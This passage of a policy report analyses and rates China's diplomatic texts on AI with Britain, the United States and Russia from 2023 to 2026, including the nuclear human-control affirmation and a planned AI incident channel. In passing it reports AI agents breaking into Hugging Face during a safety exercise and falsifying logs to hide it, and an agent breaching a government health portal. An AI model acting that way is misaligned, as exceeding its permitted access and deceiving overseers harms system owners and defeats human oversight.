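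Wang returned to the theme with Cooper in June 2026, asking Britain to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way" and to treat Chinese companies fairly. He presented the issue as mostly commercial. A British official who hears this during talks on AI may suspect that China will cooperate on safety only if Chinese firms get access.

Lloyd reported for the Press Association, in *Cooper dismisses 'cancel culture' foreign policy on visit to China*, that Cooper's British delegation carried "burner" phones, cheap devices to discard after the trip, because of concerns about Chinese espionage. Officials with these concerns are unlikely to bring detailed results from tests of frontier models. Such results can reveal which safeguards fail, and the methods for finding a dangerous ability may help someone else to build it.

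Singer had anticipated this and proposed cooperation that reveals little, such as an emergency contact or a shared threshold, neither of which requires either side to hand over a model. The Joint Commission took the blunter approach of keeping to fields that don't involve AI.

### Ratings and explanations

| Text or meeting | Who published the wording | Wording on AI | Risk | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
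| Economic and Financial Dialogue, January 2025 | Both sides, same text | "Addressing the risks of AI"; a channel of communication | R1 | C2 |
| Strategic Dialogue, February 2025 | China | A field of cooperation | R0 | C2 |
| AI dialogue, 20 May 2025 | China | "Sound, safe, and orderly development"; continued communication | R1 | C2 |
| Joint Commission, November 2025 | Joint statement | None | R0 | C0 |
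| Starmer's meetings, January 2026 | Britain | None | R0 | C0 |
| Cooper's meetings, June 2026 | China | A field of cooperation that Cooper offered | R0 | C1 |
| Cooper's visit, June 2026 | Britain | A call for international standards on AI safety and security | R1 | C1 |

The two rows for Cooper's visit get only C1 because each records a British wish without a Chinese reply. Nothing in the table reaches R2. China had reached that level alone in October 2023, and France also reached it, narrowly, in 2024. The UK did better than France on meetings. The declaration with France set up no regular talks on AI, while the UK got officials from at least nine departments and agencies into one meeting.

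There is little direct evidence that China refused, though that is the easiest explanation to suggest. Beijing had already published its sentence on human control, so it gave up nothing by repeating it, and its ambassador was calling cooperation on AI urgent. A lack of interest in London fits some of the evidence better, particularly Starmer's readouts. Cooper's remarks count against that explanation, but they came a year after the dialogue and may reflect how much more worrying AI had become by then.

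Confidentiality could explain the AI dialogue, because officials who discuss weapons or cyberattacks often prefer to leave no public record. An arms control department and a Cabinet Office would both be used to that. But confidentiality can't explain why paragraph 51 omits "human control", because the two governments chose to publish that paragraph and could have added the phrase without revealing secrets.

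Economic priorities best explain the joint texts. Finance ministers negotiated the only paragraph on AI that both sides published, and trade dominated most of what followed. *UK, China pledge to boost investment in services at London trade* (Bicer, 2026) cites British government figures for Starmer's visit of £2.2 billion in export deals and about £2.3 billion in market access over five years. Its account of the ministers' trade talks in July 2026 covers professional services, rare earths and data flows, but not AI safety. Negotiators with a trade deal to protect have little reason to spend time on a sentence about losing control of AI, and neither government has yet arranged a visit mainly about AI. The next Economic and Financial Dialogue, due by the end of 2026, will also be about the economy.

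## The China–US texts, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have never issued a joint statement on AI. Their agreements between November 2023 and November 2026 are recorded only in separate accounts, and sometimes only in one official's remarks to journalists. Even so, in November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment China did not make to France or the UK. Official talks on AI had lapsed by then, and when they resumed in 2026 the agreed wording was vaguer.

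### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between their governments. China's account listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (人工智能政府间对话) among several areas for cooperation and gave no reason for holding one. The American account rates R1 and the Chinese account R0. Both reach C2 because they promise talks.

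The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week after China's declaration with France. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. A year later Beijing put an arms control official in charge of its AI talks with Britain, so its choice of Yang may mean it saw the Geneva talks more as part of managing relations with Washington than as a meeting about the technology.

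The White House reported that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Beijing reported that both sides saw opportunities and risks in AI, and that its officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. Each government told its own public that it had complained about the other. The American account rates R2 because it refers to misuse, but this shows little common ground, since the concerns included misuse by China itself. The Chinese account rates R1. Both accounts rate C2 because the two sides were interested in staying in contact.

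No second round followed. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), in Concordia AI's newsletter, describes the next two years as a freeze in direct engagement on AI safety.

### The nuclear affirmation of November 2024

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account includes the same point, and Chinese scholars treat it as an existing consensus between the two countries.

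In early May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French position that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. China's own AI texts up to then had no such statement. According to the newsletter, the Geneva meeting produced the affirmation. This is possible, but Dean made his request before Geneva, and the two governments had other senior channels in which to settle it.

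Beijing also seems to have got some of its own wording into the passage. The presidents wanted military AI developed "in a prudent and responsible manner", and China's 2023 initiative had asked states to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. Another sentence promotes "AI for good for all", which resembles the phrase in China's UN resolution from that summer. The readout mentions that each country co-sponsored the other's UN resolution, so China must have added its name to the American one after the first list of sponsors came out.

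The affirmation covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, which is the last step in a longer process. First, sensors detect a possible attack, analysts or software judge whether it is real, and staff prepare options for the leader. AI could do much of this work while a person still makes the final decision, perhaps in a few minutes and on the basis of a false alarm. According to the newsletter's summary, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He wanted the two countries to add detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

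The sentence is hard to rate on risk. It states a principle, which would normally make it R2, but the harm it guards against is plainly the use of nuclear weapons. It narrowly rates R3, by the same reasoning applied to China's 2025 white paper on arms control. It rates C1 on commitment because the presidents "affirmed the need" for human control but did not promise to maintain it. If they had written that each country "will maintain" it, the sentence would have rated C3.

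### A second start in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue, roughly what Beijing had announced in 2023. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the visit and said they were meant to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors.

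The Chinese announcement rates R0 and C2, and Bessent's remarks R2 and C2. Bessent's aim shouldn't have been controversial in Beijing, which had called for action against AI misuse by terrorists and criminals since 2023. The Foreign Ministry may have left it out because the agenda was still open. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* introduced its experts' comments with a reference to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful about the long term and said the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework.

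The newsletter collected more detailed ideas that Chinese experts published around the visit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, and proposed a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan also wanted incident reporting, as well as exchanges on how to evaluate models. But she insisted on reciprocity, because China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the US had defined alone. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the government, was more explicit than any official text, writing that loss of control over AI could cause security problems, including nuclear and biological ones.

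Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators suspected Washington of wanting an AI summit because it feared losing its lead. The first exchange took place during the trade negotiations on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Because this exchange had already taken place, both governments could refer a few days later to the "next" exchange of a dialogue they had only just established.

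Several pressures had built up by then. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face in July during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government that finds a foreign agent in its systems has to determine quickly whether someone sent it. The trade truce was also due to expire on 10 November, and both presidents wanted a successful visit.

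### The two lists of September 2026

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), just before midnight on the 25th, Washington time. Xinhua released China's list about four and a half hours later, so Beijing had time to read the American wording first.

The table lists the AI items. The American wording comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese side's English wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and its Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's Chinese version of the same list.

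| Item | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI) | No such agreement; "AI" (人工智能) throughout |
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (中美人工智能对话) |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" (交流人工智能相关风险和惠益) |
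| Next exchange | By November | "In November 2026" (将于今年11月举行) |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (人工智能事件的沟通渠道) |

Apart from the name of the technology, the English wording is almost identical. The negotiators very probably agreed on one set of sentences, and each government then inserted its own term for the technology. The Chinese wording gives a small hint of this too. When Xi spoke about AI's "risks and benefits" in his talks with Trump, the Chinese readout used 收益, an ordinary word for gains. The list uses 惠益, which is the standard translation of "benefits" in some UN treaties and sounds more like a negotiated text.

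The dates may not conflict, since a meeting in October would satisfy "by November". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also gives that wording. But the Hong Kong outlet HK01, which summarised the American list item by item in *習近平訪美 白宮公布特朗普成果清單 重申美中經貿、AI等合作* (2026), puts the next round in November.

Outside AI, each government left out items that the other listed. According to HK01's comparison, only the American list mentions rare earths or Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of coal a year in 2027 and 2028. Only the Chinese list includes a promise that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An accident with a military AI system might fall under that memorandum or under the AI channel, and neither government has explained how the two would relate to each other.

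In May, only the White House used the phrase "fairness and reciprocity", in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). By September, the phrase appeared in both lists. China had accepted the two American terms within about four months, with "respect", a regular theme of its own diplomacy, in front of them. It did nothing similar for AI safety, although there is no sign that Washington offered it stronger wording.

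Both lists are rated R1 because "risks" and "incidents" name no particular danger. They are rated C2 because the governments agreed to talk and to set up a channel for doing so. The channel would have been rated C3 if either side had promised to report a specified kind of incident.

### The "super intelligence" label

In AI research, superintelligence means a system far more capable than humans across most fields. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, which he considers "poorly and inaccurately named". An "SI incident" can therefore involve any AI system, including an ordinary chatbot. The dialogue's American title doesn't imply a greater focus on extreme risks than its Chinese title does.

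Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term, and the White House listed its use as something both leaders had agreed to. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, an unidentified Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", and that all parties could discuss the matter further and seek consensus. This is a polite way to decline, since a government that had agreed to the term would not need to seek consensus on it.

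The Chinese list suggests that China had not accepted a new name for the technology, although the American list alone would give the impression that it had. As with the "cyber commitments" of 2016, the two lists differ in the line that one side was proudest of.

### Xi's stronger words at the White House

On 24 September, Xi said beside Trump that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". In Xinhua's readout of their talks that day, Xi also wanted the countries to guard together against the misuse and malicious use of AI (共同防范人工智能被滥用恶用), and said that people must keep control of AI technology (保持人类对人工智能技术的管控). The readout's word for control, 管控, is also used by diplomats for "managing" disagreements and is somewhat softer than 控制, the word in the 2023 initiative.

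All of this rates R2, one level above the list that China published two days later. Xi had said much the same in Shanghai in July. The agreed text therefore fell short of what he said publicly that same week at the US president's house.

China is therefore unlikely to have kept "human control" out of the lists, and the White House is the more plausible reason for the omission. Before the summit Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that this was China's position too. He has also said that the United States opposes anything "to control or stifle" the technology, so a sentence about people keeping control of machines may sound like regulation to him. It's also possible that nobody proposed the sentence, because the lists were short and mostly about trade.

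According to the Chinese readout, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. This is Beijing's summary of his words, and it closely resembles the opening of China's initiative, so the phrasing may not be his.

### What counts as an incident

Neither government has defined an AI incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which differed in that Washington and Moscow knew which weapons it was for.

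Experts who spoke to VOA differed on which incidents would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on events that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should quickly be told of anything affecting nuclear command systems.

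Whether the Hugging Face attack would have given Washington a reason to notify Beijing depends on the definition used. On Triolo's test it would have, because the agents gained unauthorised access to an American platform. On Chan's test it probably wouldn't have, unless the economic damage was severe. In Sisson's terms it was an accident during research, although a foreign victim who saw hundreds of agents at work and falsified logs could easily have taken it for a deliberate attack.

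It is also undecided who would operate the channel. Triolo expected that technical staff would need to be assigned to the work, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. On the American side, Bessent has been the project's main public representative and concentrated on the channel in the talks before the summit, but a finance ministry is an odd choice to handle emergency calls about an AI agent that is out of control. Neither list names an office in Beijing or Washington.

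Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, because officials can't warn another country about incidents that a company hasn't disclosed. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. The lists don't settle that threshold, how quickly a government must give the warning, or whether the recipient can publish what it learns. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

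### Bessent's plans and the November round

In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes ties between the two countries, Bessent went further than the September lists. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The exchange would also cover "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He described the incident channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, so an incident now had to be at least "serious" to qualify.

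Testing before release is the most concrete safety measure in any official account of these talks. But Bessent said only that he expected the exchange, and Beijing has published no matching statement. His remarks rate R2, for the principle of human judgment, and C2.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. VOA reported that it was expected around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, and the presidents discussed AI there on 19 November. But by late November neither government appeared to have announced a separate meeting of officials under the dialogue, or any document from one. The two sides may regard the presidents' conversation as the "next exchange", or officials may have met without publicity. The incident channel had no announced opening date either. Eight days earlier, Bessent had said the countries "are establishing" it, in Sputnik's paraphrase.

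### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The presidents' meeting produced several accounts of what they had agreed on AI, but no shared text about it.

In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to "guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is the English wording in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's version, as given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has "security risks" instead, presumably because "safety" and "security" both translate *anquan* (安全). Xi was again repeating his own position, so the sentence rates R2.

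Bessent gave the fullest American account in a CNBC interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Later in the interview he said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human involved. The first version would require a person to be involved each time a drone picks a target, while the second could leave that decision to the drone if a person had ordered the operation.

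The understanding is broader than the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because "involved" is a lower standard than "control" and would cover an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in five seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also notes that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese line about AI remaining under human control is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention the military. His account rates R2 and C1 until Beijing confirms it or the agreement is put in writing.

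Trump's descriptions were looser. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to set at least some minimum limits on super intelligence. When NBC asked what the minimum was, he replied that they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張's HK01 report *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會* (2026). The next day he announced at the White House that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. This was still a change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

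The only jointly agreed text from Shenzhen doesn't mention AI. It is a four-point declaration by Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. In the fourth point, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The sentence from Lima, which China and the United States had both accepted two years earlier, would have fitted there. Sun Chenghao had suggested in May that they extend it to Russia. The published text doesn't show whether any of the three objected to including it or whether none of them thought of it.

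### Ratings

| Text or meeting | Who published the wording | Wording on AI | Risk | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Each side separately | US: risks of advanced AI; China: a dialogue | US R1, China R0 | C2 |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Each side separately | US: misuse, including by China; China: opportunities and risks | US R2, China R1 | C2 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Each side separately | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | R3, narrowly | C1 |
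| Beijing, May 2026 | China | An intergovernmental dialogue | R0 | C2 |
| Bessent on Beijing, May 2026 | US, orally | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | R2 | C2 |
| Washington lists, September 2026 | Each side separately | "Risks and benefits"; an incident channel | R1 | C2 |
| Xi in Washington, September 2026 | China | "Always under human control"; preventing misuse | R2 | C2 |
| Bessent's speech, November 2026 | US, orally | Testing before release; human judgment in command | R2 | C2 |
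| Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | China | "Always remains under human control" | R2 | C2 |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, November 2026 | US, orally | Humans involved in major military operations | R2 | C1 |
| Trump on Shenzhen, November 2026 | US, orally | "Joint guardrails" | R1 | C2 |
| Three-way declaration, November 2026 | All three, same text | None | R0 | C0 |

Xi's rows are C2 because he said China was ready to keep talking, which counts as C2 in texts China writes alone. The sentence with the highest risk rating is one the US had publicly requested, and it concerns a weapon both countries have long experience negotiating over. Neither government has endorsed a similar sentence about an AI system escaping its operators' control, the type of event the new channel is most obviously for.

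### The most the relationship can bear, or a start

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve. He argued that the US leads in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each side has reason to fear that cooperation will help the other. But he said the talks could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

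Events in November support his argument about competition. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, and two Chinese ministries objected. The day after the meeting, Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who concluded that Washington wants to manage risks jointly and keep its technological advantage. Chinese officials may doubt that it can do both, especially if American risk assessments are later used to justify more chip controls.

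Others thought the channel mattered more than the trade results. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that analysts thought the channel might be the summit's most consequential outcome. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted the two governments to start by explaining how they see the risks of advanced AI and what each can do at home to reduce them, which he called "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be something to build on. Triolo thought a channel was useful precisely when relations are bad, provided it survives.

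McGuire also sees some value in the talks, and none of the others predicted a broad agreement, so they differ mainly on whether a small arrangement will grow. The history since 2023 supports McGuire's view, because the first dialogue also began with a promise by the two presidents and met only once. The optimists can answer that the Lima affirmation came six months after that meeting, and that both governments now have a practical reason to talk that they lacked in 2024. If a Chinese AI agent got into an American hospital's network, or the reverse, officials would want a way to contact the other government.

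## China's texts with Russia, developing countries and other partners

Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued long joint statements at summits in May of 2024, 2025 and 2026, each with a passage on AI. The three passages show that Russia objects to the United States deciding who gets advanced technology. Nothing in them suggests that Russia wants a warning about frontier models, and it did not sign the Bletchley Declaration. The statements therefore show what China signs when its partner is mainly worried about the United States.

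This section closely compares only China's statements with Russia. It does not compare China's bilateral texts with developing countries, the European Union, Germany, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Australia or Switzerland. Some of those texts may well include wording on AI, so their absence from the table below is not evidence of what China agreed with those partners.

### May 2024: an exchange of endorsements

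Putin began his visit to Beijing on 16 May 2024, two days after American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva and less than two weeks after Xi's declaration with Macron. In *Letter dated 4 June 2024*, the Chinese and Russian ambassadors to the UN, Fu and Nebenzia (2024), asked the UN to circulate the presidents' statement. The quotations here come from the UN's English translation of the Chinese and Russian originals.

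The main AI passage is in the security section. The presidents "attach great importance" to AI and agree to cooperate on its "development, security and governance". "Security" presumably translates *anquan*.

Russia then welcomes China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and China welcomes Russia's "governance guidelines in the field of AI", which the presidents don't identify. Such exchanges predate the AI texts. PISM's *A Strategic Partnership with Borders*, a study of Sino-Russian documents, found that in 2022 Russia supported China's "community for the common future of humanity" while China supported Russia's idea of a "just and multipolar order". Russia may therefore have welcomed the AI initiative more out of diplomatic habit than because it had read it closely.

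China's commitments to Russia are firmer than those it made to France. The two presidents agree to "establish and make good use of regular consultation mechanisms" on AI and open-source technologies, to coordinate their positions when international bodies discuss AI regulation, and to support each other's AI conferences. On 22 August 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks governments' decisions on digital policy, the two countries announced a working group to exchange experience on AI regulation and the AI industry. Russia therefore had a standing body with China within about three months of the presidents' agreement, while France and the United States had none.

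The presidents agree to address "various cybersecurity risks, including those related to AI". The French declaration is rated at the low end of R2 partly because it has a very similar clause on cyber threats, so this statement gets the same rating. It is also rated C2. Neither text mentions any danger more serious than ordinary cyberattacks.

In the sharpest sentence, which criticizes other states, the presidents oppose the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to obstruct other countries' AI development and block the global AI supply chain. The phrase comes from China's 2023 initiative. Russia is under heavier sanctions than China, so it had strong reason to accept this wording.

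The statement leaves out the initiative's sentence about terrorists and criminal groups misusing AI. That sentence would have fit easily in the paragraph just before the AI passage, which is about terrorism and organised crime and in which the presidents promise to face "other new challenges and threats" together. The statement also leaves out the initiative's sentence about AI always remaining under human control.

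Russia welcomed the initiative that contains both sentences without repeating its contents, and France and China did the same with the Bletchley Declaration. Neither reference raises the rating. If welcoming a document meant accepting everything in it, the French declaration would count as a warning of catastrophe. In the same month, Beijing agreed to welcome a British-drafted declaration with France and its own initiative with Russia. It didn't ask either partner to welcome both, or at least didn't get them to.

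### May 2025: hegemony and machine learning

Xi was in Moscow from 7 to 10 May 2025 for the 80th anniversary of the Soviet victory over Germany. In the Chinese version of the 8 May statement, reprinted in lcbackerblog's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), the AI paragraph is no longer in the part on security. It is now between a paragraph condemning sanctions and one on humanitarian aid.

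The Chinese and Russian presidents support a central role (核心作用) for the UN in governing AI and stress respect for national sovereignty, the laws of each country and the UN Charter. Xinhua made the UN's role its headline in *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025), and CGTN (2025) used it as a subheading. Unlike China's statement with France a year earlier, the text with Russia does not pair sovereignty with "fundamental rights".

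The presidents then say that "machine learning" (机器学习) helps countries develop and should not become a geopolitical tool for individual countries to maintain their hegemony (个别国家维护霸权的地缘政治工具). Beijing's diplomatic texts normally use "artificial intelligence", so the narrower technical term may have come from a Russian draft. The phrase "mobilised" works in the declaration with Macron may similarly have come from a French draft, though one unusual word is weak evidence in either case.

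The hegemony phrase is also new. China's 2023 initiative, its founding text on AI, includes the complaint about monopolies but not the accusation of hegemony, so the statement China signed with Russia is harsher about the United States. The two countries condemn American hegemony throughout their joint statements, and either could have added the phrase to the AI paragraph.

The support for Chinese projects is longer and more specific than in 2024. Russia:

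- "appreciates" (赞赏) China's work on the UN resolution on AI capacity building of July 2024;
- "welcomes" (欢迎) China's capacity-building plan of September 2024;
- is willing to cooperate through a UN Group of Friends on AI capacity building and through a China–BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation (BRICS is the group of emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa).

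Russia also supports China's World AI Conference in Shanghai that year, and China supports Russia's Global Digital Forum. The text no longer mentions the 2023 initiative. This is probably because Beijing had newer projects to promote, the most active then being capacity building, rather than because Russia had changed its mind.

The paragraph mentions no danger from the technology, so it rates R0, with C2 for the promised cooperation. The sentence on hegemony could be read as a warning against misuse, which would make it R2, but the presidents are complaining about who dominates AI, and the same complaint could be made about oil or shipping. Elsewhere in the statement, they list "crimes using new technologies" (运用新技术犯罪) among global security threats, next to terrorism and drug trafficking, without mentioning AI.

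### Military AI, without human control

On the same day, the two governments issued a separate statement on nuclear and other strategic weapons, the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Its sentence on AI notes the need for more cooperation on "the issues of military application" of the technology, as quoted in English by Interfax (2025). The Chinese version, carried by Xinhua (2025), names one forum for this cooperation, the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets in Geneva. These weapons can choose and attack targets without further human intervention.

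The sentence sets out no rule for such weapons and rates R0 and C2. The omission is more striking because the governments soon go on to reaffirm the ban on biological weapons and call for a convention against chemical and biological terrorism, without suggesting that AI could make either danger worse. Six months later, in its own white paper on arms control, China called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent".

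In early May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to commit to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Biden affirmed the need for such control in November 2024. The main statement by Xi and Putin in May 2025 does not mention human control over that decision. It reaffirms the January 2022 pledge by the five recognised nuclear powers to prevent nuclear war, and calls on the other signatories to honour that pledge.

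Russia may be one reason the sentence is missing. It may not want to limit its own systems, or it may be saving the concession for talks with Washington. The sentence is also missing from the declaration that Xi, Trump and Putin issued in November 2026, the other text on nuclear risk that Russia helped to write. But the American and Chinese lists of September 2026 lack it too, and Russia had no part in those. Perhaps none of the three governments has raised the matter since Lima.

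Almost nothing is known about what China and Russia say to each other in private about military AI. Zhou's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’* reported on talks between officials in Beijing, using Moscow's account. The Russians described "a detailed exchange of assessments" and said the meeting confirmed "the closeness of the Russian and Chinese approaches", but did not say what those approaches were.

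### May 2026: risks return, in general terms

Putin came to Beijing on 19 May 2026, four days after Trump left, and the joint statement that followed is more than 11,700 words long. Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation* gives the AI passage in a machine translation from the Chinese. TASS's *Russia, China oppose use of AI by individual countries to maintain dominance* gives parts of it in the Russian state agency's English.

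The language on hegemony reappears, this time agreed by both sides. The presidents oppose individual countries using AI as a geopolitical tool to maintain a "hegemonic position", in the translation from Chinese, or a "dominant position", in the TASS version. If the translations are faithful, the Russian text is a little milder than the Chinese.

This time the presidents also mention danger. They support more international cooperation to gain the benefits of AI and deal with its "potential risks and challenges", a phrase in both translations. TASS ties the risks to the "implementation" of AI, which would suggest that they come from how people use AI rather than from the systems themselves, but the translation from Chinese has no such limit. The phrase rates R1 on either reading. The AI passage contains none of the stronger terms that China had already used on its own, such as human control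 or dual-use chemicals.

According to TASS, the presidents also repeated their intention to cooperate "on the military application of artificial intelligence technologies", both bilaterally and in international forums. Digital Watch's *Russia–China Summit signals deepening cooperation across AI, industry, and digital economy* (2026) interpreted this as collaboration on developing and using AI in military contexts, which may go too far. The 2025 Chinese text referred to cooperation on the *issue* (问题) of military applications and gave the Geneva expert group as an example. If the presidents were repeating that intention, they probably meant diplomacy. But without the word "issue", "military application" could also cover joint weapons projects, and neither government would have an interest in clarifying the wording.

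Russia also welcomes China's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organisation, though this does not commit it to joining. In the same statement, according to a Xinhua summary printed in Hubei Daily, Russia "supports" (支持) China's Global Governance Initiative, Xi's general plan for the international system. This is a stronger verb than "welcomes", and France had only "appreciated" the initiative five months earlier.

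Digital Watch concluded from the two summits that China and Russia appear more comfortable than China and the United States with sensitive subjects such as military AI. The Russian summit produced a joint text and the American one did not. But the Chinese and Russian presidents mentioned military AI without setting any limits on it, and it is easy to agree to cooperate when neither side asks the other to give anything up. The talks with Trump led, four months later, to a channel for reporting AI incidents. Published accounts of the Russian statements don't include one.

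The visit's practical results also show little sign of AI. The official list has 40 cooperation documents, on subjects from nuclear fusion to animal feed inspections, and none has AI in its title. A memorandum on innovation between China's science ministry and Russia's economy ministry may cover AI.

### Ratings for the Russian texts

| Partner and date | Strongest risk phrase on AI | Support for Chinese AI initiatives | Risk | Commitment |
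|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 16 May 2024 | "Cybersecurity risks, including those related to AI" | Welcomes the Global AI Governance Initiative | R2, low end | C2 |
| Russia, 8 May 2025, main statement | None | Appreciates the UN capacity-building resolution; welcomes the capacity-building plan | R0 | C2 |
| Russia, 8 May 2025, strategic stability (AI sentence) | None; "issues of military application" | None | R0 | C2 |
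| Russia, 20 May 2026 (AI passage, in translation) | "Potential risks and challenges" | Welcomes the proposed World AI Cooperation Organisation | R1 | C2 |

The two 2025 texts with Russia came a year after the first one, and after the first Chinese framework to describe AI competing with humans for control. Beijing's growing attention to loss of control didn't carry over into what it signed with Moscow. The consistent C2 ratings are justified, but they refer to cooperation on industry, the UN and shared positions against the United States.

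### Developing countries: support through the UN

China's most widely supported text on AI is the UN capacity-building resolution of July 2024, which had more than 140 co-sponsors. A list that long must include most developing countries. The co-sponsors backed help with computing, training and access, but that does not mean they endorsed the 2023 initiative, which has sentences on human control and terrorism.

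The Group of Friends that Russia promised to work through met at UN headquarters on 5 May 2026, with more than 120 representatives attending, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). Ambassador Fu Cong, who had signed the letter with Nebenzia two years earlier, chaired the meeting with Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo. The speakers included Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and Chen Jiachang, China's vice-minister of science and technology.

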